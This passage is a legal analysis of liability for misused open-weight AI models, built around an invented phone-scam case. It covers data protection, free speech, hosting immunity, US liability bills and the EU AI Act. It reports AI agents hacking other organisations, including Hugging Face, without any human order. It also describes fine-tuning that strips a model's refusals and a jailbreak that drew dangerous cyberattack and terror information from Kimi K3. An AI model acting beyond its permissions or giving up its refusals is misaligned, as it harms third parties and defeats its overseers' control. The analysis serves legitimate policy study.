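A model designed to reveal or imitate particular people in its training data is never anonymous. The Board's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. Regulators must assess other models case by case. Such a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its weights and the chance of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone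 else is reasonably likely to use to get that data.

That test is harder for an open-weight model to pass. Users can remove a filter that blocks answers containing phone numbers, so the developer has to show that the weights themselves reveal no personal data.

In the invented case, if users can extract the earlier victims' phone numbers from the altered model, its weights are personal data and the downstream developer needs a legal basis for posting them. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the CJEU has held since 2003 that this exemption doesn't cover publishing data to the whole internet. The company that released the original model isn't responsible for numbers someone else added, but it must be able to justify any personal data its own training left in the weights.

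Anyone who later uses such a model, for example a bank that builds it into a customer service, also has duties. The EDPB expects them to check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data, by asking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the model is truly anonymous, however, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR.

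Courts have so far said more about whether models contain their training data in copyright cases than in data protection cases. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because simple prompts could reproduce them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Neither court applied the GDPR, but the Munich reasoning is closer to the EDPB's test because both depend on whether somebody can extract the original information.

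## Free speech and hosting immunity as defences

A victim who proves every element of a claim can still lose if the defendant was exercising free speech or only storing somebody else's file. Both defences are strongest in the United States. The First Amendment's protection of speech limits private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, because a court that orders damages is using the state's power. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what other people post.

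### When computer code counts as speech

In the 1990s the US government treated posting encryption software online as exporting it, which required a licence. Two professors challenged the rule. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express and test ideas. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

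The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds lower courts in its region. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy might need a licence. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. This protection did not guarantee that Junger could post his programs, because code also makes computers do things. The government may restrict code for that reason if it shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

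A court can agree that a release is speech and still rule against the releaser. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that even object code, the form a machine runs, can be speech between programmers. It still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit took a narrower view, holding that code is not automatically speech. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns, had challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to unlicensed residents. The court said that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something, and that a judge should look at who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain any of this.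 The court added that a law against distributing ransomware is not unconstitutional just because ransomware is code.

Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the appeals courts now disagree. In *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article on a gun-rights site, Edwards (2026) reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can request a response, so the order is weak evidence that the Court will take the case.

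### From a mushroom guide to a murder manual

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers who ate poisonous mushrooms sued their guidebook's publisher for negligence as well as product liability. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate unless it takes that duty on, for instance by guaranteeing the contents. The court later applied this rule in *Sinai v. Books*, where the claimant had lost only money.

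*Winter* helps a releaser less than it first appears to. The publisher in that case had neither written nor edited the guide, and the readers complained that the guide was wrong, whereas a phone scam does harm because the information works.

The leading case on accurate but dangerous instructions arose from three murders in 1993. James Perry killed a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million the boy had received for an earlier injury. Perry had a copy of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting.

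Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions. For the purpose of that argument, it accepted that it had meant to attract and help criminals, and that it had helped Perry. The Fourth Circuit rejected the argument in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997), holding that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who gives detailed instructions with the specific purpose of helping people commit crimes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, and Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided what it had intended.

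The ruling may also help people who publish to the general public. The judges thought the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher only foresaw or knew that somebody could misuse the information. They did not have to decide the point, because Paladin had conceded more than foresight or knowledge.

Software can also lose free speech protection. The Fourth Circuit relied on *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), in which the defendants had distributed a program for recording and analysing illegal bets. The *Mendelsohn* court called the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep that protection.

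### The judgments, the weights and the fraud adviser

In an American court, the university lab in the invented case would have a strong speech defence, because its dataset is readable text about what courts decided. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a broadcaster pay damages for accurately reporting a name from public court records. The defence would be weaker if the lab had rewritten the judgments as answers to a criminal's questions.

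The European Convention on Human Rights protects the publication of information, including research, but allows restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. That protection would probably not defeat a claim over 5,000 phone numbers left in the file, since the lab could have published its research without them.

No court seems to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so they look more like object code, and even more like a machine part. The company would reply that researchers exchange and study weights, and that releasing them communicates a scientific result. Under the Third Circuit's approach, it would need evidence of that. A technical paper published with the model would help, but a web page that only urged businesses to build customer-service bots would suggest that the company released the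 weights for practical use.

Whether a model's output counts as speech is a separate issue. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output does. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband has similarly argued in federal court that free speech does not protect the company. The company that released the original model may not need to win this point. If it had no purpose of helping criminals, it can rely on the Fourth Circuit's remarks about foreseeable misuse, although another court could decline to follow them.

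The downstream developer cannot rely on those remarks. The Fourth Circuit listed four things from which a jury could infer Paladin's intent even without the company's concessions. The table applies them to two versions of the hypothetical developer, both of whom post the same file.

| Evidence of intent | *Hit Man* | Model advertised for phone scams | Model offered as a legal study aid |
|---|---|---|---|
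| Declared purpose | Described itself as an instruction book on murder | Planning scams | Understanding fraud cases |
| Encouragement | Glamorised contract killing | Coaches and reassures the fraudster | The same, if anyone asks it to |
| Marketing | Mail-order catalogue promising to teach how a professional avoids getting caught | Links on criminal forums | A listing among legal tools |
| Genuine lawful use | None that the judges found believable | Very little | Studying judgments |

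The first developer's position is close to that of the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. The second has a real defence, unless the model proves useless for studying law and very effective for running scams.

### Why Section 230 protects hosts better than model makers

The main sentence of Section 230 is 26 words long. Reason quotes it in full: in substance, no provider or user of an online service is to be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out what a defendant must show:

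- it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information;
- somebody else provided that information.

The hosting site in the invented case probably meets all three conditions. It runs a website, the victims complain that it distributed the altered model, and the downstream developer supplied the file. The nearest ruling concerns "pig butchering", a scam in which criminals befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. Claimants sued Google over scam apps in its Play Store, alleging that it had falsely advertised the store as safe. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims, but let the claimants rewrite them.

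No reported decision seems to apply the section to a site that stores model weights. Victims could argue that weights are a tool and not "information", but the claims against Google failed even though apps are also tools.

Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), American courts have generally held that a site keeps its Section 230 protection even after someone reports harmful material. If a bank told the host exactly which model the gang was using, the host could ignore the warning without becoming liable to the 40 victims. But Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so the host could still face federal prosecution, as Backpage's officers did.

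A host can also lose protection by helping to make the material. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) covers a case against EZ Lynk, which runs a type of app store for "tunes", software that changes how a vehicle performs. The government alleged that some tunes defeated emissions controls. In August 2025 an appeals court let the case continue because the government also alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with their creators. The hosting site would be in the same position if its staff helped the developer improve the fraud adviser.

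Section 230 gives the company little protection because the company made the weights itself. The lab's position is less clear because judges wrote the judgments. A ruling in Goldman's roundup held that LiveRamp, which compiled personal dossiers for sale, was itself the provider of those dossiers. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit refused protection to a business that had allegedly turned criminal records into misleading summaries. The lab might therefore be protected for the text it copied, but not for anything it rewrote.

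California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that Section 230's protection for a "user" covers an individual who reposts someone else's words. The person who reposted Microsoft's withdrawn image generator may therefore have a better defence under the statute than Microsoft.

### Generative AI under Section 230

A company that runs a chatbot has a harder time claiming that somebody else provided the output. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told Reason that he did not think it covers AI output. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects the defence that a model only rearranges other people's words, because human authors do that too and are still responsible for the result. Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in its defence when Fortune (2025) covered the issue.

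In two March 2026 rulings about Facebook adverts, courts distinguished between helping to write an advert and distributing it. The judge in *Bouck* rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the adverts' wording, while the court in *Suddeth* accepted the defence because the claim concerned how Meta's algorithms spread the adverts. The *Bouck* claimants still lost a few months later, when the court held that federal securities law overrode their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

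Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that platforms could lose protection for adverts their own AI tools produce if other courts agree with the March ruling. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes growing reluctance among courts to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal. These rulings come from trial courts and concern unproved allegations, so appeal courts could still reverse them.

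The distinction affects model-hosting sites, because some let visitors try an uploaded model without downloading it. In the invented case the gang downloaded the model, so the host only stored a file. If the gang had instead written its scripts using the model on the host's site, the victims could argue that the host's own computers had generated them, much as Meta's tool had allegedly helped to write the adverts. The host would answer that the developer supplied the model and the gang supplied the prompts.

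Congress has left the courts to decide whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have excluded generative AI, but the bill lapsed.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the section is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, criticise the ruling, arguing that quick dismissal was the section's main benefit. Unlike a large platform, a volunteer-run model archive may be unable to afford a longer case and have to settle a claim it would have won.

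### Hosts under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal file if the host has no actual knowledge of the illegal content. Against a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove the file or block access. The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything users upload, and a host does not lose protection merely because it checks files voluntarily and in good faith.

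Anyone can send a host a notice, and it counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice with a police report and a link to a page headed "for phone scams" might be enough, but a complaint that a model answers questions about crime would not be.

Even the better notice has a weakness, because a file is illegal only if it breaches EU or national law or relates to an activity that does. Because Germany has no tool offence for phone scams, a German host could argue that the model was not illegal until somebody used it in a fraud.

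Suppose the host received a clear notice after the gang had cheated 15 people and ignored it while the gang cheated the other 25. Article 6 would still exempt the host from liability for the first €120,000 of losses, but not for the remaining €200,000. Losing the exemption does not make a host liable, though, so those 25 people would need a claim under national law and would have to show that removing the model would have prevented their losses. It almost certainly wouldn't have, because the gang already had its own copy, although prompt removal does protect people from gangs that have not yet downloaded the model.

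The exemption may not help with personal data. In December 2025 the CJEU held that an online marketplace could not use the older version of this rule to avoid its GDPR duties over an advert that contained a woman's photographs and phone number. Claimants will probably cite that judgment against a site that hosts a dataset full of phone numbers, although the advert in that case also made false and highly sensitive claims about the woman.

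### The Ultraman ruling in Hangzhou

Chinese courts have ruled against a platform that hosted models made by its users, in a copyright case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models, which other users could run to produce new pictures of him. The holder of the Chinese rights sued the platform and won in the Hangzhou Internet Court in 2024, and the city's intermediate court upheld the decision that December.

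The court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe copyright, because it should have known what they were doing and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The platform had not infringed directly, because the users had chosen and uploaded the pictures. The court judged what the platform should have known from the kind of service it ran, how it made money, how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, and what precautions were available. It ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan, roughly €4,000.

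On this test, a lack of complaints would not be enough to protect the host in the invented case. The host would struggle to defend itself if it had recommended a model labelled for phone scams and taken a share of the subscription fees. It would be much safer if it had stored the same file free of charge among a million others under the name "legal assistant". A moderator can recognise Ultraman at a glance, but could identify a fraud adviser with an innocent name only by asking it how to commit fraud.

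## Unsettled rules in the United States

American law has not settled whether downloadable weights are a product, or whether the company in the invented case owes strangers any duty to protect them from fraud. State law governs those questions for now, but Congress may override it. No American court seems to have decided a claim against the publisher of an open-weight model that criminals misused. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

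The Trump administration says it prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Several members of Congress think existing law is too weak to provide that guarantee. None of their proposals is law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The table shows how four of these proposals would apply to the invented case.

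| Proposal | Free release of weights | Dataset | Model altered by a stranger | Money lost in the phone scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Only if weights count as an AI agent | No | Depends on what counts as a reasonable safeguard | No, because it concerns hacking |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear | Perhaps, if the model itself dealt with the victims |
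| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Probably | Probably not | Yes, unless the alteration alone caused the harm | Probably, if the victims prove causation |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (Blunt Rochester and Sheehy) | No | No | No | Only against the impersonator |

The last of these is the only one written for scams. WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* describes a new offence of getting money by using technology such as AI to impersonate a real or invented person. It would cover a gang member who poses as a bank employee with an AI-generated voice, but not the company that published the model, because publishing a model is not impersonation.

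### Hacks that nobody ordered

The liability bills of autumn 2026 followed incidents in which AI companies' own agents hacked other organisations, including the model host Hugging Face. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on liability for such incidents on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that the need to prove intent can limit hacking laws in these cases because that standard was written for human offenders.

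Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of what happened at OpenAI, they would read like an indictment with a confession in it. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that a crime would still be hard to prove. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at these companies had told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks this defence weakens with every incident, because only the first company could say it had no idea its agents might do such a thing.

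A company that releases a model is in a different position from one that runs it. If the gang in the hypothetical case had used the altered model for hacking, someone would have intended the crime, and the difficulty would be finding that person. The company was not running the model, so it could not check logs or shut the model off. Kajunju's argument applies only in part. After enough reports of misuse, the company would know that some strangers use its models for hacking, but such general awareness is usually not enough for accomplice liability.

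LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and making both strictly liable for serious physical injury or death connected with one. Neither proposal would help the 40 victims, who were not hacked or physically hurt. They would benefit more from another point in his testimony, that state tort law is already flexible enough to apply to AI.

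### The Hawley–Murphy bill

At about the same time, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call, the plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both.

Two fuller accounts give a test for developers' liability that is easier to meet than recklessness. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) and the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) both say that an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do. This test is close to negligence, because a company can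 have "reason to know" of a danger it never thought about. 葉 reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

The bill does not cover the phone scam. If the gang had used the altered model to break into computers, the company would have two arguments. One is that it did not develop an agent, because weights do nothing until someone connects them to software that lets them act. This argument is strong for a plain language model but weak if the company trained the model to operate a computer and released it with software for doing so.

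The other argument is that the original model's refusal to help with hacking was a reasonable safeguard. Prosecutors would answer that a refusal is no safeguard if anyone can remove it with some computing time. If a court agreed, releasing any open-weight model that is good at hacking would become very risky, because nobody has yet shown a safeguard that reliably survives fine-tuning. Congress could choose that result, but a court would probably want it stated explicitly, not left implicit in the word "reasonable". On a milder reading, a company that tested its model and released it with working refusals has done enough. The person who then removed the refusals would be the obvious defendant, provided the bill treats someone who modifies an agent as its developer.

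Early reports differ on whether the bill had been introduced. Roll Call and LaCasse wrote of plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had done so. The bill faces opposition from Hawley's own party. At the hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China.

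### The CLAIM Act draft

A week after the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

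The 40 victims are third parties because they never bought or used the company's model. Under a rule like Trahan's, they would not have to prove that the company skipped a test or ignored a warning, and the court would not apply the Learned Hand calculation. They would still have to prove causation, which strict liability does not make easier.

They would also have to show that a law about agents covers the scam. That should be possible if the altered model talked to the victims itself, but hard if it only wrote a script for the gang to read out. Even if the model did talk to the victims, the company would argue that the agent was no longer its own once a stranger had retrained it.

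The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes the usual argument for strict liability in a summary of one of its model state bills. It argues that developers keep their design and safety decisions inside the lab, and "victims can't prove what they can't see" (Future of Life Institute (2026)). This is only partly true of open-weight models, because an expert can download the weights and test them, but the training data, the safety tests and the emails about whether to release usually stay private. The institute would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so its bill would not cover the phone scam either.

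### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act is older and much more detailed than the other liability bills. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, after parents testified about chatbots that harmed their children. Hawley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that if parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car, they should be able to sue the maker of a chatbot.

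The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, instructions or warnings, and for breaking an express promise about the system. The developer would also be strictly liable for distributing a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

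Applied to the invented case, the bill gives these answers:

- **Free release.** The bill speaks of "sale or distribution", which suggests that a free download is enough, and the liability sections contain no exception for open-source software.
- **Dataset.** An AI system means software, tools or applications that use algorithms or machine learning to make or assist decisions, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A file of court judgments does none of that, so the university lab is probably safe.
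- **Fraud.** Nothing in the words "used or misused" limits them to lawful conduct, and a phone scam is a foreseeable misuse of a model that writes persuasively. Lost money probably counts too, since the section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and most harm to businesses is financial.

The altered model is a harder case. The bill excuses the original developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". The company would argue that the fine-tuning alone made its model dangerous. The wording favours the victims, who would answer that the scam needed both the fine-tuning and the weights, so the modification was not the sole cause. The exception also does not cover the claim for careless design, but for that claim the victims would normally have to describe a reasonable alternative design, which is as difficult as it is under present law.

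A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would reverse this outcome. It treats the developer of a leading AI model as the manufacturer except where a third party "has substantially altered the model". The company could therefore get out of the case by showing that a downstream developer had done so. Both texts are meant to make developers pay, but they lead to opposite results for open-weight models because of the word "solely".

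Under the AI LEAD Act, a downstream developer who substantially modifies a system would be liable in much the same way as the original developer, because the bill's definition of a developer includes both. A user who intentionally misuses a system would also be liable. A use that the original developer intended would count as neither modification nor misuse. If the developer never stated an intended use, a court would infer one from the system's target market and how the developer distributed it. Developers therefore have a reason to put the intended uses of their models in writing.

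Several less prominent provisions would matter to anyone deciding on a release:

- The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the release and the harm came earlier. A company cannot recall weights it published in 2025, so this amounts to new liability for an old decision.
- Terms and conditions that unreasonably limit liability under the Act would be unenforceable, and many model licences disclaim all liability.
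- Courts could award legal fees, which might make a claim for €8,000 worth bringing. State attorneys general could sue as well.
- If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, a business that deployed the system could be liable in its place. An American bank that built its customer service on a foreign company's free model could end up answering for that model's defects.

Durbin and Hawley's bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not seem to have advanced since. Durbin did not run for re-election and leaves the Senate in January, so the bill will need a new lead sponsor. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, noted when the bill appeared that two pending chatbot lawsuits could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care. One of them, *Garcia*, has since settled without an appeal.

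### What open-source advocates object to

Developers of open models have made the same objection since 2024, when California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable for misuse of a model, even though no developer can predict every use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, for partly different reasons.

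The argument is strong against a rule that makes a developer liable for every altered copy of a model, as the AI LEAD Act nearly does. It is weaker against a rule limited to foreseeable risks, because any developer can foresee that somebody will alter a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have also written to policymakers asking them not to ban open-weight models. 葉 summarises their reasons as stronger defence and more transparency. These companies have a stake in the outcome, most obviously Nvidia, because people who run their own models need chips. Their reasons can still be sound, since a bank, for example, can use a free model to look for scam patterns in its own records.

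Dario Amodei doubts that open models help defenders on balance, though his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in that view. 葉 also reports that Mindgard, a British security firm, got Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and terrorist plots. Mindgard did this by "jailbreaking" the model, or getting round its refusals, without altering its weights. In a lawsuit, this would be stronger evidence against the developer than harmful output from a fine-tuned copy, because the developer could not blame a stranger's changes to the model.

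### Proposals to override state law

The negligence and product liability claims that the 40 victims might bring arise almost entirely under state law. A federal statute that displaced state law could therefore end their case even if it did not mention fraud.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. It recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The invented case involves exactly that kind of conduct, but it is less clear what "penalising" includes. A fine or a prosecution is plainly a penalty, while damages compensate a victim. The framework would also let states keep enforcing general laws, including laws against fraud, and a victim could argue that negligence law is a general law. No court has to decide these questions, because the framework is only advice to Congress. The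 recommendation is also in tension with Bessent's statement six months later that creators should be liable for what they build.

Three drafts would combine an override with new duties:

- Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, also from March, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points out that it overrides certain state AI rules but lets states protect people more strongly than it does, and may leave a good deal of general state law in place.
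- The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers thought it unlikely to get through the House.
- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would make developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block unsafe releases and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had published no text by the middle of that month.

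The third combination is the worst for the victims. The federal duty would not cover the loss of €320,000 to a phone gang, which is not a catastrophe in the sense the senators mean. Their other claims would depend on which state laws the bill preserved. If it overrode only statutes written specially for AI, the victims would keep the weak negligence claim they have now. If it also overrode ordinary tort law, they would have no claim against the company.

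Supporters of an override argue that a developer cannot build a different model for each of fifty states. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has long warned that differing state rules burden small companies most, because they cannot afford the lawyers. Differing rules are a real problem for open releases, because the releaser cannot keep a file out of one state. But the argument is stronger against fifty sets of testing and reporting rules than against negligence law, because manufacturers of ladders and medicines have operated under fifty versions of negligence law for a century.

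Opponents object mainly to removing state rules before any federal ones exist. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order puts pressure on states but does not repeal their laws. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz responded with a bill to reverse it. Their announcement, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium* (Office of Senator Chris Murphy), accepts that Congress has a responsibility to act but argues that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest in the meantime".

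### State laws already in force

California's AB 316 stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one defence, but a claimant must still prove their case, so Mills goes too far in describing the law as making the deploying firm liable. Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and California statutes normally take effect the following January, so the start date is probably January 2026 rather than January 2027, as Mills states.

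AB 316 would make little difference to the company in the invented case, because the company would blame the downstream developer and the gang, and the law still lets defendants point to other people's fault and dispute causation. It would matter more to a downstream developer whose model called the victims by itself, since that developer's first defense would be that the model acted on its own.

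Another California law, SB 53, has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. They must report serious safety incidents, and the biggest companies must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the state attorney general can seek fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. The scam victims could not sue under SB 53. But if the company had published a promise to test its models for misuse and then skipped the tests, the victims could offer that promise as evidence of what the company considered reasonable care.

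Texas's position is close to the White House's. Since January 2026, its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has prohibited developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage crime, with civil penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the offender cannot correct. It also protects a defendant when another person uses the system for a prohibited purpose. The company is therefore safe under the Texas law, but the downstream developer can be penalized if the model's page advertised phone scams. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the victims would get nothing from it directly.

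Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, comes closest to a civil version of a tool offence. The legislature passed it to protect musicians from voice cloning, but it covers everyone's voice. It allows a lawsuit against anyone who makes available software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not agreed. The statute does not require payment, so a free upload can qualify. It does not cover a general model that can imitate thousands of voices. If the downstream developer had fine-tuned the company's model to sound like one real bank manager and posted it, that manager could sue the developer under the Act, but the 40 people who believed the voice would need another legal basis for a claim.

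## Unsettled rules in Europe and Asia, and fraud that crosses borders

The European Union has a general statute on AI, unlike the United States, where Congress has not passed one. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that publish models, but it gives no right to compensation to people defrauded by criminals using those models. South Korea and Japan also have AI statutes, but neither deals much with misuse by third parties. China's most relevant rule is an offence that its legislature added to the criminal code in 2015, years before capable chatbots were available to download.

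### What the EU AI Act requires of a releaser

The AI Act regulates AI systems and models, so it imposes no duties on the university lab in the invented case for publishing court judgments. The company probably has some. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A business that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must:

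- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

An open-source release is exempt from the first two duties if the weights and basic information about the model are public. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, and that the company must not make money from the model. Charging for commercial use counts as making money, as does collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is used only for security. The product liability rules have a similar test, so a company that collects downloaders' email addresses for marketing could lose both exemptions.

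Models with "systemic risk" lose the open-source exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not specify how developers should keep reducing the risks once other people have copied a model's weights.

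Models developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. A university that shares a model's weights with three other universities should qualify. If it posts the weights publicly under a licence that allows any use, a regulator could argue that research is no longer the sole purpose.

Someone who fine-tunes a model rarely takes on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they apply only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In Kim and colleagues' Korean experiment, fine-tuning took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 10²⁰ operations in that time. A third of 10²³ is more than 300 times as many. The downstream developer in the invented case, who faces the greatest risk under criminal law, therefore has no duties as a model provider,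 however dangerous the altered model is.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that these guidelines don't bind anyone, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court could decide that removing a model's refusals matters more than how much computing power the removal took.

The developer might still break a different part of the Act, which bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause them significant harm. Open-source systems are not exempt from this ban, and it could plausibly cover a version of the altered model that telephoned victims and posed as their bank. But supplying a system counts as putting it on the market only if the supplier does so in the course of a business, and a private individual who uploads a model for free probably isn't doing that.

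### Does a breach of the Act help a victim in court?

Suppose the Act required the company to test its model for misuse and it did not. The Commission could fine the company, but the 40 victims would get none of the money. They would have to persuade a national court that the breach supports a claim under national law.

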